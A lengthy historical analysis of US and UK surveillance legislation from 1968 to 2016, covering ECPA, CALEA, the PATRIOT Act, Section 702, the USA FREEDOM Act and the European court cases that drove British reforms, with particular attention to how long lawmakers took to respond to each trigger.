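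The firms selling the new services wanted clearer rules. Philip Walker of GTE Telenet, a data network company, spoke for the Electronic Mail Association at hearings published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (1986). He said his industry had no clear standards to follow when agencies asked for customers' information, although such requests were not yet common. The association was two years old and had more than 60 members. Industry revenue was about $250 million a year, and analysts expected it to grow roughly tenfold by the early 1990s.

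Mobile telephone companies had a similar problem, because anyone with a suitable radio scanner could listen to their customers' calls. Sales of the new services depended on people trusting them. Robert Kastenmeier, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the hearings, described the bill as "in large part, a response to these legitimate business concerns". The American Civil Liberties Union also supported the bill.

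Congress also had technical advice from the Office of Technology Assessment, a nonpartisan agency that studied technology for legislators. The agency's 1985 study, *Electronic Surveillance and Civil Liberties*, found that 35 of 142 federal agencies used or planned to use electronic surveillance, according to the Associated Press report *Americans' Privacy Exposed by New Technology, Congress Told* (Byrd, 1985). The study identified five points at which someone could obtain an e-mail: on the sender's terminal, in transit, in the recipient's mailbox, on paper, and in the provider's own files. The law gave little or no protection at most of these points.

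The Justice Department initially objected to several provisions. After testifying in March 1986, it negotiated with the companies and the House subcommittee, and those talks produced a new bill in June. The new bill expanded the list of crimes for which the department could tap voice calls, allowed more officials to apply for a tap, and eased the procedure for suspects who kept changing telephones. The department then strongly supported the bill.

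The remaining opposition came largely from radio hobbyists, who argued that merely listening to mobile calls should not be a crime. The Senate Judiciary Committee rejected the argument but ensured that accidental reception would not be an offence. It also reduced the penalty to a $500 fine for first-time offenders who listened to unscrambled calls without an unlawful or financial motive.

The House committee approved the bill 34 to 0, and the full House passed it on 23 June 1986 after a debate in which nobody opposed it. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 October, the House accepted the changes the next day, and President Reagan signed the act on 21 October.

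The trigger lag from Leahy's letter is two years and nine months. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (P.L. 99-508)*, a list of the documents behind the law, starts with House hearings in November 1983, and counting from those would add three months. Counting from the October 1985 technology study gives just under a year, but the study came too late to be the trigger because Leahy and Kastenmeier had introduced their bills the month before.

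Congress also legislated for the new services sooner after their introduction than it had for the telephone. The first commercial cellular telephone network in the United States had opened only in October 1983, and government demands for e-mail were still unusual when Walker testified. Because the companies had an interest in the subject, Congress did not have to wait for a scandal.

### How the 1986 act works

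One of the act's three parts extends the 1968 wiretap rules to mobile calls and to e-mail and other data in transit, so police need a court order based on probable cause to intercept them. Data still get less protection than speech. For example, police can seek to intercept e-mail in any federal felony investigation, but they can seek voice taps only for a list of crimes.

Another part, the Stored Communications Act, covers messages and records that a provider is holding. It makes it a crime to break into someone's electronic mailbox and restricts what providers can disclose. Its rules for government access, as enacted, had several levels:

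| What investigators want | What they need | Notice to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| A message in electronic storage for 180 days or less | A warrant | Not required by this part of the act |
| A message in electronic storage for more than 180 days | A warrant, or a subpoena or court order showing relevance | Required with a subpoena or order, though agencies can delay it |
| Files held by a remote storage or processing service | The same choice, whatever the files' age | The same rule |
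| Records about the customer, without message content | A subpoena, warrant, court order or the customer's consent | Not required |

The final part contains the rules for pen registers and for trap and trace devices, which record the numbers of incoming calls. A Senate subcommittee added trap and trace devices to these rules in August 1986.

Kastenmeier had asked whether the bill might become obsolete as the 1968 law had. Walker thought its general wording would last. The drafters had avoided limiting the law to devices then on sale, and Stanford CIS (2010), a law-school centre on technology, later called the act "a model of smart lawmaking" for its period. According to Brookings, Congress expected the act to last one or two decades before it needed an update.

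### Why 180 days?

If an e-mail reached a provider's computer on 1 March 1987 and stayed in storage there, investigators needed a warrant to get it until 28 August. From 29 August, a subpoena with notice was enough. Some agencies can issue subpoenas themselves, without a judge's approval or probable cause.

The rule made some sense when subscribers connected by telephone, downloaded their messages and read them on their own machines. Disk space cost tens of dollars a megabyte. CJR (2013), a journalism review, says that perhaps 10 million people used e-mail in 1986 and that providers deleted old messages because they had no room for them. *Our Quaint Electronic Privacy Protections* (2012) describes the resulting assumption that customers did not care about messages they had left with the provider for six months. The Senate Judiciary Committee wrote that providers often kept copies for about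 three months, so a 180-day limit would have seemed generous.

The rule also followed from *Miller*. The Senate committee feared that the Constitution might not protect information held by a computer company, and modelled the stored-data rules on the Right to Financial Privacy Act. The House Judiciary Committee reasoned that a message kept for more than six months was closer to an ordinary business record held by a third party. Congress therefore gave recent e-mail more protection than it thought the Constitution required, and treated older e-mail much like bank records.

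Whether legislators should have known better is debatable. The Disruptive Competition Project's *ECPA And The High Cost of Tech Short-Sightedness* points out that users of electronic bulletin boards already stored data on remote machines, and that by 1985 engineers were writing standards for storing mail on servers that were always running. The Senate committee's own report describes doctors keeping medical files in offsite data banks. Nobody could have thought those files were abandoned, yet the act let investigators use a subpoena to obtain files held by a remote computing service, however recently they had been stored.

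Few people in 1986 could have predicted that storage would become cheap enough for ordinary users to keep every message for life. The law professor Orin Kerr argues that the whole design of the 1986 act reflects a network with high storage costs. Once those costs fell, the amount of mail available by subpoena grew without any vote in Congress.

### A judge's video rentals

In 1987 Reagan nominated Robert Bork to the Supreme Court. Bork, a judge, doubted that the Constitution contained a general right to privacy. Michael Dolan, a reporter for the *Washington City Paper*, asked a video shop for the Bork family's rental history and got a list of 146 films. The paper published his article on 25 September. The list was not embarrassing, but members of Congress also rented videos and could easily imagine their own lists being published.

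Reagan signed the Video Privacy Protection Act on 5 November 1988, thirteen months after the article. It lets customers sue a shop that discloses what they rented. Police need a warrant, a grand jury subpoena or a court order to see the records. An agency's own subpoena is not enough, although the 1986 act accepted one for a seven-month-old e-mail. The Senate bill originally protected library borrowing records too, but its sponsors dropped that part because they could not settle how much access to give law enforcement.

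## Digital telephony, September 11 and Snowden, 1992 to 2015

The US Congress passed the surveillance laws of 1978 to 1988 mostly in response to scandals, court rulings or business concerns. Over the next two decades, the government itself more often asked for new laws. The FBI wanted telephone networks it could still tap, the Justice Department wanted wider powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the intelligence agencies wanted relief from the 1978 act. Congress agreed each time, but at very different speeds. It was slower to correct a use of the new powers that most of its members had not foreseen.

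### The FBI's case for tappable networks

Tapping a telephone used to require finding the pair of copper wires that served one customer. By the early 1990s companies were replacing those wires with fibre-optic cables that carried many conversations at once. Call forwarding could send a suspect's calls to another line, and some mobile networks lacked the capacity for all the agencies that wanted to listen. In the reverse of a technology shock, the new equipment threatened to take away a capability that the law already covered.

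Existing law required companies to help with an authorised tap but did not specify how they should build their networks. In March 1992 the Justice Department was circulating a proposal to set requirements for network design. An Associated Press story, reprinted in Phrack's *The Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992), reported that telephone companies would have to install suitable technology and could raise their rates to pay for it. The FBI's draft bill followed in May (FBI, 1992).

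By September the proposal covered much more than telephones. In *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal*, Leahy (1992) gave the Senate an analysis by a coalition of civil liberties groups and telephone and computer companies. The coalition listed e-mail services, office switchboards, banks' private networks and bulletin boards run from home computers among the systems that might need to be redesigned. Providers that did not comply within three years would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

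The coalition thought the cost was out of proportion to the problem. Courts had authorised 856 wiretaps in 1991, and the country had more than 138 million telephone lines, so it seemed cheaper to adapt only the lines being tapped. The coalition also warned that criminals might discover a backdoor built for the FBI, and that foreign customers might refuse to buy American equipment that had one.

The FBI said technical obstacles had kept agents from seeking or carrying out numerous court orders. The coalition replied that equipment design had never caused a problem with an authorised tap. Both claims could be largely true if agents gave up before applying for orders, and nobody outside the government could count the taps they never requested. The FBI also argued that it only wanted to preserve the status quo. That argument was weaker, because no earlier statute had let the government object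 to a network for being hard to tap.

The bill gained little support until Louis Freeh, who became FBI director in 1993, lobbied extensively for it, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Ethics and the Law on the Electronic Frontier* (2005). Thomas Wheeler, the head of the mobile telephone industry's trade association, came to support the bill in 1994 and later recalled sealing his support with "a gentleman's handshake" with Freeh (*Testimony of Thomas E. Wheeler*, 1997). The House Judiciary Committee published its report on the bill, *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), on 4 October. Congress passed the bill three days later, and President Clinton signed it on 25 October.

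### The bargain of 1994

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act requires telephone companies to be able to isolate a target's communications and deliver them to the government when agents have a court order or other lawful authority. The act does not widen the grounds for a wiretap. It also prohibits the FBI from dictating equipment design and requires companies to protect communications that agents have no authority to intercept.

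Congress also authorised $500 million to reimburse the companies, mainly for adapting equipment installed before 1995. The companies had to bear most of the cost of making newer equipment comply. Critics of the 1992 draft had complained that it would make telephone customers pay the whole cost.

The largest concession in the act that the U.S. Congress passed was an exemption for "information services". The day after the vote, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, explained that the design rules would not apply to online services such as the internet (EFF, 1994). In the same act, Congress tightened the 1986 rules on records of who had exchanged e-mail with whom, requiring investigators to get a court order instead of just a subpoena.

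Disputes over the act continued after the compromise. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* reports that the FBI soon claimed that the act required mobile companies to build in a way of locating customers, and that agents could keep listening to a conference call after the suspect had left it. According to the article, the location demand breached assurances the FBI gave while Congress was drafting the law. The number of mobile customers rose from 16 million in 1994 to more than 50 million in 1997, so these disputes affected far more people than they would have when Wheeler and Freeh reached the compromise.

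The internet exemption shrank without a vote in Congress. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, extended the tapping rules to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. An appeals court upheld the decision the next year. The 1994 act let the commission treat a provider as a telephone company if its service had replaced a substantial part of the local telephone network. Such a power can shorten the delay between new technology and new rules, but it also lets officials change a bargain that legislators made.

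### Forty-five days in 2001

Two days after the September 11 attacks, the Senate passed a package of anti-terrorism measures as an amendment to a spending bill. Senators had received the text half an hour before debating it. Wong (2005) reports in *The making of the USA PATRIOT ACT I* that the Senate had already passed nearly half of the provisions about eighteen months earlier. One provision extended pen register orders from the numbers a telephone dialled, which they had covered in 1986, to the "routing" and "addressing" information of e-mail and web browsing.

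That change could make it harder to separate metadata from content. A dialled number identifies a telephone, but the address of a web page can include the words someone typed into a search engine. The final law excluded the contents of communications from pen register orders but did not define where an address ends and content begins.

Attorney General John Ashcroft had asked his department for a larger bill. Viet Dinh, the official in charge of it, collected about 50 proposals from agents and prosecutors. Most had come up before in some form, several of them during the debates over the 1996 anti-terrorism law. Feingold (2001), in *Statement Of U.S. Senator Russ Feingold*, described the result as a mixture of powers "seemingly drafted in haste" and items from an old FBI wish list that Congress had rejected. The Justice Department cited the tools' history to defend the law, arguing in *The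 USA PATRIOT Act* that investigators had used many of them against drug dealers and organised crime for decades.

An earlier terrorist attack had not been enough to get the proposals passed. In May 1995, a month after the Oklahoma City bombing, the Senate blocked an amendment to allow emergency wiretaps in terrorism cases. Ashcroft, then a senator, voted to block it. Congress took a year to pass the law that followed the bombing.

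In 2001 Ashcroft gave Congress his text on 19 September and wanted it passed by the 21st. Senator Leahy, who led the negotiations for the Senate, described the schedule in the Congressional Record (2001):

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 25 September | Ashcroft answers senators' questions for an hour and three quarters |
| 30 September | Leahy reaches agreement with the administration on several points, which it withdraws within two days |
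| 4 October | Leahy and others introduce a Senate bill |
| 11 October | The Senate passes it, 96 to 1 |
| 12 October | The House passes a similar bill in place of the one its own committee had approved |
| 24 October | The House passes the final version, 357 to 66 |
| 25 October | The Senate passes it, 98 to 1 |
| 26 October | President Bush signs the USA PATRIOT Act |

The Senate never sent the bill to a committee for amendment, and no formal conference reconciled the two chambers' versions. Senators who had sent Ashcroft written questions were still waiting for answers when they voted. Goitein points out that Congress passed the 341-page act almost as soon as its sponsors introduced it, before many members had time to read it. That is a fair description of how Congress handled the final text, although much of it had been public since early October.

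The delay that Ashcroft complained about changed the bill. The original would have let prosecutors use foreign wiretaps of Americans that would have been illegal in the United States, and let the government freeze a suspect's unrelated assets before a conviction. Senators had both provisions removed. They also required a court order for school and university records. But the main surveillance powers remained, and ACRL's *Washington Hotline*, a librarians' newsletter, called the law "only modestly changed" from Ashcroft's proposal.

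Feingold, who cast the only Senate vote against the Patriot Act, objected to several of the powers that remained in it. One let police monitor an intruder on a computer without a warrant if the computer's owner agreed. He thought the wording might also cover an employee who used a work computer for Christmas shopping. Another loosened the rules for wiretaps under FISA, the 1978 act on foreign intelligence. Gathering intelligence previously had to be the primary purpose of such a wiretap, but the new law required only that it be a "significant" purpose.

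Feingold's most accurate warning concerned section 215. Under FISA, the FBI could already get a suspect's travel, hotel and car rental records. Section 215 let it ask the FISA court for any business's records about anyone, if it wanted them for a terrorism or espionage investigation. He told the Senate that the government could apparently "go on a fishing expedition and collect information on virtually anyone".

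A national commission later found that the agencies had ample intelligence about the September 11 plot but failed to share it and act on it. If so, the parts of the law that allowed agencies to share information addressed the failure more directly than the new powers to collect it. Leahy considered the sharing provisions the most serious departure from the safeguards of the 1970s, because they let criminal investigators pass information about innocent people to intelligence officers.

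### Which powers had an expiry date

The administration tried to remove the sunset clause during the negotiations, and the House bill would have allowed five years. The final act set 31 December 2005 as the end date for sixteen provisions. Some of the most disputed powers had no end date at all:

| Section | Power | Expiry at the end of 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 206 | FISA wiretaps that follow a target between telephones | Yes |
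| 215 | FISA orders for any business records | Yes |
| 217 | Monitoring of computer intruders without a warrant | Yes |
| 218 | FISA wiretaps where intelligence is a "significant purpose" | Yes |
| 210 | Subpoenas for more kinds of customer records | No |
| 213 | Searches of homes with notice only afterwards | No |
| 216 | Pen registers on internet traffic in criminal cases | No |

The choice of which sections would expire seems to reflect bargaining more than any judgement about risk. The Congressional Record shows that negotiators took sections 210 and 216 off the list in the final two weeks. Both apply in ordinary criminal investigations unrelated to terrorism.

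In December 2005 the House voted 251 to 174 to renew the expiring powers. The Brewton Standard's *Patriot Act set to expire at end of 2005* (2005) reported that the Senate vote to end debate was 52 to 47, short of the 60 votes needed. Congress passed two short extensions, and in March 2006 it made fourteen of the sixteen provisions permanent and set new expiry dates for the other two, sections 206 and 215. The deadline also led to some changes in the law, including a right for companies to challenge section 215 orders.

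### The warrantless programme

The Senate voted to block renewal on 16 December 2005. That morning the *New York Times* had revealed that the NSA was intercepting Americans' international calls and e-mails without court orders. Senator Charles Schumer of New York said the report had greatly influenced his vote.

President Bush had authorised the programme, code-named Stellar Wind, on 4 October 2001, the day Leahy introduced his bill. He approved this surveillance outside FISA while agencies were negotiating with Congress over new FISA powers. The programme collected the content of communications between suspected foreign terrorists and people in the United States, and large quantities of metadata. Goitein calls the content collection a clear violation of FISA, since the PATRIOT Act had loosened the conditions for a FISA order without removing the need for one. The administration argued that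 the president's wartime powers and Congress's September 2001 authorisation of military force made the programme lawful.

Attorney General Alberto Gonzales, Ashcroft's successor, said the administration had not asked Congress to change the law because some members had advised that an amendment would be difficult, if not impossible, to obtain. Yet within weeks of the attacks, Congress had approved almost everything the Justice Department publicly requested. The obstacle may have been that a public bill would have had to describe the programme, and so expose it.

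The disclosure alone did not lead to a statute. The House passed a bill in September 2006, but the Senate did not act on it. The government turned to the FISA court, where one judge approved a version of the programme in January 2007. A second judge rejected the legal theory behind the orders when they came up for renewal that spring. On 1 May the director of national intelligence, Mike McConnell, asked senators to "modernize" FISA.

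Congress passed the Protect America Act just before its summer recess, and Bush signed it on 5 August 2007. It removed the need for individual orders when the target was probably abroad, and let the attorney general and the intelligence director authorise collection for up to a year. The act was to last six months. After a short extension, it lapsed in February 2008 because the two chambers disagreed about whether to protect telephone companies from lawsuits over the secret programme. Collection could continue under authorisations already in force, the first of which were due to expire in August.

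The FISA Amendments Act became law on 10 July 2008. It created Section 702, protected the companies from the lawsuits, and required a court order to target an American abroad. Section 702 had its own sunset clause, originally set for the end of 2012.

### How the internet upset the 1978 rules

Under the 1978 act, whether the NSA needed an order depended largely on where it collected a message. The requirement also covered messages stored inside the United States. These rules worked while foreigners' communications mostly stayed outside American territory or travelled by satellite.

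A computer breaks an e-mail into packets, and network equipment sends each packet by whichever route is most efficient at that moment, regardless of national borders. *Automated Databases and Hand-Typed Queries*, a Texas Law Review article on Section 702, describes the United States as the centre of the international cable network. Many foreigners also used American e-mail companies.

If a man in Karachi wrote to a man in Frankfurt in 2006, and both used accounts with a company in California, the NSA could intercept the message in Pakistan without an order. To get the copy in California, it had to show a FISA judge probable cause that the target was an agent of a foreign power. Neither man was American or had visited the United States, so the additional protection came entirely from where the company kept its computers.

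Telephone numbers usually indicated which countries the callers were in, but e-mail addresses did not. An analyst therefore could not know in advance whether a target's next e-mail would go to Frankfurt or Detroit.

The Texas Law Review article concludes that foreign targets with no link to the United States were receiving "inordinate legal protection". The intelligence agencies had a good case on this point, but it did not follow that they should also receive a foreigner's messages to and from Americans without an individual order. Congress could have dealt separately with communications between two foreigners, although agencies often cannot tell in time whether a communication involves an American. The 2008 act covered both kinds.

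### Approval of procedures

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence send the FISA court written certifications each year describing broad categories of intelligence, such as counterterrorism or weapons proliferation. The court reviews the certifications and the agencies' rules for choosing targets, handling information about Americans and, since 2018, searching the collected data, but it does not approve individual targets.

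If an NSA analyst wants the e-mail of an engineer in Shenzhen, the process works roughly as follows:

1. The analyst checks that the engineer is reasonably likely to be outside the United States. If nothing shows whether he is an American citizen or permanent resident, she may presume that he is not.
2. She records why he is likely to have foreign intelligence. He does not have to be a spy or a suspect, because the definition includes information related to US foreign affairs.
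3. The government gives his e-mail address to his American provider, which must hand over his messages. This is "downstream" collection, also known as PRISM. The NSA can also look for the address in traffic on the main internet cables, which is "upstream" collection.
4. The NSA keeps checking his location and status, and must stop if he turns out to be an American or enters the United States.

If the engineer writes to a former classmate in Boston, the government gets both sides of the exchange. Officials call this "incidental" collection because the classmate was not the target. The agencies must delete irrelevant information about her and usually conceal her name in reports. The law forbids "reverse targeting", or choosing the engineer in order to read the classmate's mail, but enforcing that ban depends on knowing the analyst's purpose.

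The government was collecting more than 250 million internet communications a year under Section 702 in 2011, and the number of targets grew from 89,138 in 2013 to 291,824 in 2024. The FISA court issued 839 orders in 1996, then a record, so it could hardly have examined hundreds of thousands of individual applications. But the comparison also supports critics, because collection could reach this scale only after Congress stopped requiring an application for each person.

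### The telephone records database

Stellar Wind had also gathered records of Americans' telephone calls. In May 2006 the government moved this part of the programme to section 215, and the FISA court began ordering telephone companies to hand over their call records daily. The records included the numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not its content. The NSA kept them for five years.

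An analyst who had reasonable suspicion that a number was linked to terrorism could look up its contacts, then their contacts, and then the contacts of those. If each number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, the first step would reach 100 numbers, the second 10,000 and the third a million, few of which would have any other connection with the suspect.

Since 2006, section 215 had required records to be "relevant" to an investigation. The government argued in secret, and FISA judges agreed, that the whole national database was relevant because it would contain some useful records and analysts couldn't know which ones in advance. On the constitutional question, they relied on *Smith v. Maryland*, the 1979 ruling about one suspect's dialled numbers. Brookings (2016) reviewed years of hearings and debates and found that Congress had wanted to strengthen investigations of "specific, named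 persons".

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a FISA court order requiring a Verizon company to provide all its customers' call records daily. Further stories that week described PRISM. The source was Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, who said the public should decide whether such programmes were right. Brookings' *Beyond Snowden* (2016) credits his disclosures with forcing the government to become more accountable for mass surveillance.

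The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, published its review of the telephone programme in January 2014. Three of its five members concluded that section 215 did not authorise the programme, for four reasons. The records had no connection to a particular FBI investigation when the government collected them. The government collected nearly every telephone record in the country, which made the word "relevant" meaningless. The companies had to produce records they had not yet created, whereas the statute seemed to cover only existing ones. Finally, the statute allowed the FBI to obtain records, but these went to the NSA.

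The board found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a terrorism investigation. In one case the programme had arguably helped to identify an unknown suspect, who had sent money abroad and was not plotting an attack. The two dissenting members thought the programme lawful and noted that judges had approved it repeatedly, though those judges had heard only from the government.

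By then President Obama had limited searches to two steps from a starting number and told officials to get a judge's approval for each starting number, except in emergencies. In May 2014 the House voted 303 to 121 for a bill to end the bulk collection. In November the bill got 58 votes in the Senate, two fewer than it needed to proceed.

On 7 May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that section 215 had never authorised the programme. The judges did not decide whether it violated the Constitution, and did not order it to stop, because section 215 was due to expire on 1 June and Congress was debating the replacement. The House passed a new version of the bill six days later, 338 to 88. Senate leaders wanted to renew the old law unchanged. They blocked the House bill on 23 May but could not pass an extension, and section 215 expired.

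Obama signed the USA FREEDOM Act on 2 June 2015, hours after the Senate passed it by 67 votes to 32. Under the act, the telephone companies kept the records. To search them, the government had to give the FISA court a specific term, such as a telephone number, and could trace contacts up to two steps from it. The act also banned bulk collection under several other powers and let the court appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases. The NSA stopped its bulk collection of telephone records at the end of November.

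### How long each law took

| Statute | Trigger | Trigger lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 assistance act | The FBI's proposal becomes public, March 1992 | 2 years 7 months |
| USA PATRIOT Act | Attacks of 11 September 2001 | 45 days |
| Protect America Act | McConnell's request, May 2007 | 3 months |
| FISA Amendments Act | The warrantless programme becomes public, December 2005 | 2 years 7 months |
| USA FREEDOM Act | The Verizon order becomes public, June 2013 | 2 years |

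An agency's request did not guarantee a fast law. The FBI waited longer for the 1994 act than critics of the telephone database waited for reform after Snowden. Of the two fastest laws, one followed an attack and the other a warning about gaps in counterterrorism, and the affected industry had much less influence over them than it had in 1994. The Protect America Act would look slower if measured from the *New York Times* report, which came twenty months before it.

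The total lags are longer. Congress enacted Section 702 six years and nine months after the president authorised Stellar Wind, and the USA FREEDOM Act thirteen years and eight months after. If disclosure is dated to the 2013 leak, secrecy accounts for most of the second delay. But *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls, although officials did not confirm it and no document proved it. Counting from that article, Congress took nine years to act after disclosure.

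### The leak, the ruling and the expiry date

Expiry dates forced Congress to vote on Section 215 in 2006, 2010 and 2011, and each time it renewed the section without changing the telephone programme. Most members and nearly all voters did not know how the government was interpreting the section. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon warned that Americans would be angry when they learned of the secret interpretation, but secrecy rules prevented him from saying what it was. The leak therefore probably contributed most to the 2015 reform. It gave the public an official document, and it gave the American Civil Liberties Union, a Verizon customer, the evidence to bring the case that became *Clapper*.

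The leak led to a new law only once Congress faced the expiry of section 215. In July 2013, weeks after the leak, the House rejected a proposal to cut off the programme's funding by 217 votes to 205. The Senate blocked a reform bill in November 2014, when opponents risked little because the existing law stayed in force. By the end of May 2015, blocking reform meant losing section 215 altogether, including ordinary requests for business records, which almost everyone supported. On 31 May, hours before the deadline, senators voted 77 to 17 to take up the bill they had blocked eight days earlier.

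The effect of the appeals court's ruling is harder to isolate because it came only weeks before the deadline. A House committee had approved the new bill on 30 April, and the House had passed a similar one the year before. The ruling probably mattered most to the senators who wanted a simple renewal. The court had just found that the existing wording did not cover the programme, so if Congress had repeated that wording, the government would have had to defend the programme despite the ruling.

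Congress left the main rules of Section 702 intact in 2015, although Snowden had exposed PRISM in the same week as the telephone database. No appeals court had ruled against PRISM, and Section 702 was not due to expire until the end of 2017. The comparison with the telephone programme is imperfect because the oversight board had found Section 702 valuable and largely lawful, so legislators had less reason to end it. It still suggests that the leak created the demand for reform and that the expiry of the telephone programme's legal authority determined when the Senate had to respond.

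## Britain, Germany and the European courts, 1978 to 2024

The US Senate acted in 2015 because part of the country's surveillance law was about to expire. European courts can create similar pressure. They have repeatedly found that a form of surveillance lacked a proper legal basis, so the government had to change the law or stop the surveillance, and they have sometimes set a deadline.

### Why a missing statute is itself a violation

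Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty that covers most of Europe, including Britain and Germany, protects private life and correspondence. A state may interfere only "in accordance with the law", and only where a democratic society needs it for a purpose such as preventing crime. In *Case of Malone v. the United Kingdom* (1984), the European Court of Human Rights held that secret surveillance meets the first condition only if it has a basis in domestic law that the public can find. That law must make reasonably clear when officials may listen and on what conditions. Internal rules that a minister can change at will are not enough, even if officials follow them.

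In the United States, *Smith v. Maryland* had left police free to record dialled numbers without any federal statute, but under the European Convention on Human Rights the lack of a statute can itself make the practice unlawful.

The Strasbourg court had also made it easier to bring a case. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers challenged a 1968 law on secret surveillance, although they could not show that anyone had monitored them. The judges upheld the law because they found its safeguards adequate, but they accepted that its mere existence interfered with the rights of everyone it might cover.

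European courts differ in what they can do after finding a violation. The Strasbourg court can declare a breach and award money, and a committee of member governments then checks whether the state has complied. Under European Union law, national judges can refuse to apply a conflicting statute. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can strike a statute down immediately or keep it in force until a fixed date.

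### *Malone* and the act of 1985

James Malone, an antique dealer from Surrey, went on trial in 1978 for handling stolen goods. Details of one of his telephone calls appeared in a police officer's notebook, and the prosecution admitted that the home secretary had signed a warrant for the tap. No statute set out when ministers could authorise tapping. British officials had tapped calls from time to time since the telephone was introduced. Until 1937 the police made arrangements with the Post Office, which ran the network. Ministers then began signing warrants as a matter of policy, and an official committee described the system in a public report in 1957.

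Malone sued the police and lost. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, held in 1979 that tapping was lawful "simply because there is nothing to make it unlawful". He also found that English safeguards compared badly with West German ones, and wrote that the subject "cries out for legislation". The government decided against legislation in April 1980, arguing that a statute would let courts inquire into matters that had to stay secret. In 1981 it defeated an attempt to put tapping rules into a telecommunications bill and did not adopt a royal commission's recommendation to legislate.

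The Strasbourg court ruled unanimously for Malone on 2 August 1984 because it could not tell which parts of the procedure were binding law and which were at the minister's discretion. Ministers had, for example, twice widened the definition of "serious crime" since 1969 without going to Parliament. The judges also found a breach in the Post Office's practice of supplying the police with records of dialled numbers, the kind of record at issue in *Smith*.

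But the court did not decide whether the British safeguards were good enough, so the government could comply largely by writing its existing practice into a statute. The home secretary, Leon Brittan, told the House of Commons in March 1985 that ministers "neither seek nor want any additional powers" (Hansard, 1985). He defended the existing powers by citing a police estimate that interception had led to about 5,000 arrests in ten years.

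The *Interception of Communications Act 1985* became law on 25 July, just under a year after the judgment, and took effect the following April. It made unauthorised interception a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison. Ministers continued to issue the warrants, on grounds of national security, serious crime or the country's economic well-being. A tribunal of five lawyers could quash an improper warrant and award compensation, and a senior judge would review the system.

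These safeguards were hard to use. If the tribunal found no breach, it gave no reasons and did not tell the complainant whether there had been a lawful tap or no tap. Home Office guidelines still governed hidden microphones. According to an LSE briefing on interception law, the act also provided no oversight of call records, although the Strasbourg court had just ruled on them.

The 1985 act created a new criminal offence and a tribunal, but it barely changed whom ministers could tap. Harriet Harman, an opposition MP, had called the bill a "licence for Governments to snoop", which was too harsh given those two additions. Still, by the standard Judge Pettiti set in a separate opinion in *Malone*, the act mostly legalised existing practices. He had wanted laws that "do not merely legalise practices but define and delimit them", with judges in control.

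The total lag was at least 48 years, counting from the first ministerial warrants in 1937. Secrecy cannot explain the 28 years of delay after the 1957 report.

### *Halford* and the act of 2000

The 1985 act covered only public networks, and no British law regulated interception on the Merseyside police's internal telephone network. Alison Halford, an assistant chief constable in the force and the highest-ranking woman in British policing, brought a sex discrimination case in 1990. In *Case of Halford v. the United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights found it reasonably likely that Merseyside police had tapped her office telephones, which were on that network, to help defend themselves against her claim. On 25 June 1997 the court found a breach and awarded her £10,000.

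Britain paid within two weeks but took three years to change the law. The home secretary announced a review in September 1998 (Hansard, 1999). In March 1999, 21 months after the judgment, the Home Office sent guidance to police chiefs and government departments. That December, the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers recorded a British promise to introduce a bill when parliamentary time allowed (*Case of Halford against the United Kingdom*, 1999).

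The Human Rights Act 1998 was due to take effect on 2 October 2000. It would let people bring Convention claims in British courts instead of applying to Strasbourg, where Malone had waited five years for a judgment. Green (2011), in *Why RIPA matters*, explains that the government needed an express legal basis for many kinds of covert work before the Act took effect. The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, known as RIPA, became law on 28 July 2000, nine weeks before the deadline.

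RIPA replaced the 1985 act. Besides covering office telephones, it set rules for obtaining billing records, bugging homes and cars, and using informants and undercover officers. The Home Office wrote in its official notes, *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* (2000), that the interception changes went beyond what human rights law strictly required, because the communications industry had changed since 1985.

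RIPA restrained agencies by requiring them to show that surveillance was necessary and proportionate, but it also gave them a new power to demand the key to encrypted data. Ministers still issued interception warrants, and a senior officer of the body seeking someone's call records could approve the request.

The Strasbourg court later found faults in both statutes, but Parliament had already replaced each one by the time the court ruled. On 1 July 2008 the court found a violation in the interception of civil liberties groups' messages under the 1985 act between 1990 and 1997 (5RB, a barristers' chambers, summarises the case). The groups had complained of warrants covering "very broad classes of communications", according to The Irish Times' *Liberty and Other organisations -v- the United Kingdom*. In 2021 the court found similar faults in bulk interception under RIPA.

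### The emergency act of July 2014

An EU directive of 2006 required telecommunications companies to keep the metadata of everyone's communications, including locations, for between six months and two years. The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the directive invalid on 8 April 2014. According to *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), the court accepted that keeping such data could help to fight serious crime. But it objected that the directive covered people with no link to any crime, did not limit police access to sufficiently serious offences, and did not require a court or independent body to approve access in advance.

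Britain's retention rules rested on that directive. Without a legal duty to keep the records, companies had to delete those they no longer needed for business. The Home Office's *Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act 2014 Explanatory Notes* (2014) give the timetable of the replacement:

| Date in July 2014 | Step |
|---|---|
| 14 | The government introduces the bill |
| 15 | The Commons completes every stage |
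| 16 | The Lords begins its debate |
| 17 | The Lords finishes, and the bill becomes law |

The government introduced the bill 97 days into the 100-day trigger lag. The EU court had set no deadline, so the government was largely responsible for the rush in Parliament.

The Home Office maintained that the act added no investigatory powers. That was fair for the types of data companies had to keep, which did not change. It was less convincing for foreign companies. Some of the largest had questioned whether RIPA applied to them, and the new act stated that it did, which for them was hard to distinguish from a new obligation.

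Two MPs, David Davis and Tom Watson, challenged the new act in court. In July 2015 the High Court declared that it broke EU law because it did not limit access to the records to serious offences or require prior approval by a court or independent body. The EU court had identified both problems before the bill was written. The High Court's *Order* (2015) disapplied the faulty parts, but delayed the effect until after 31 March 2016.

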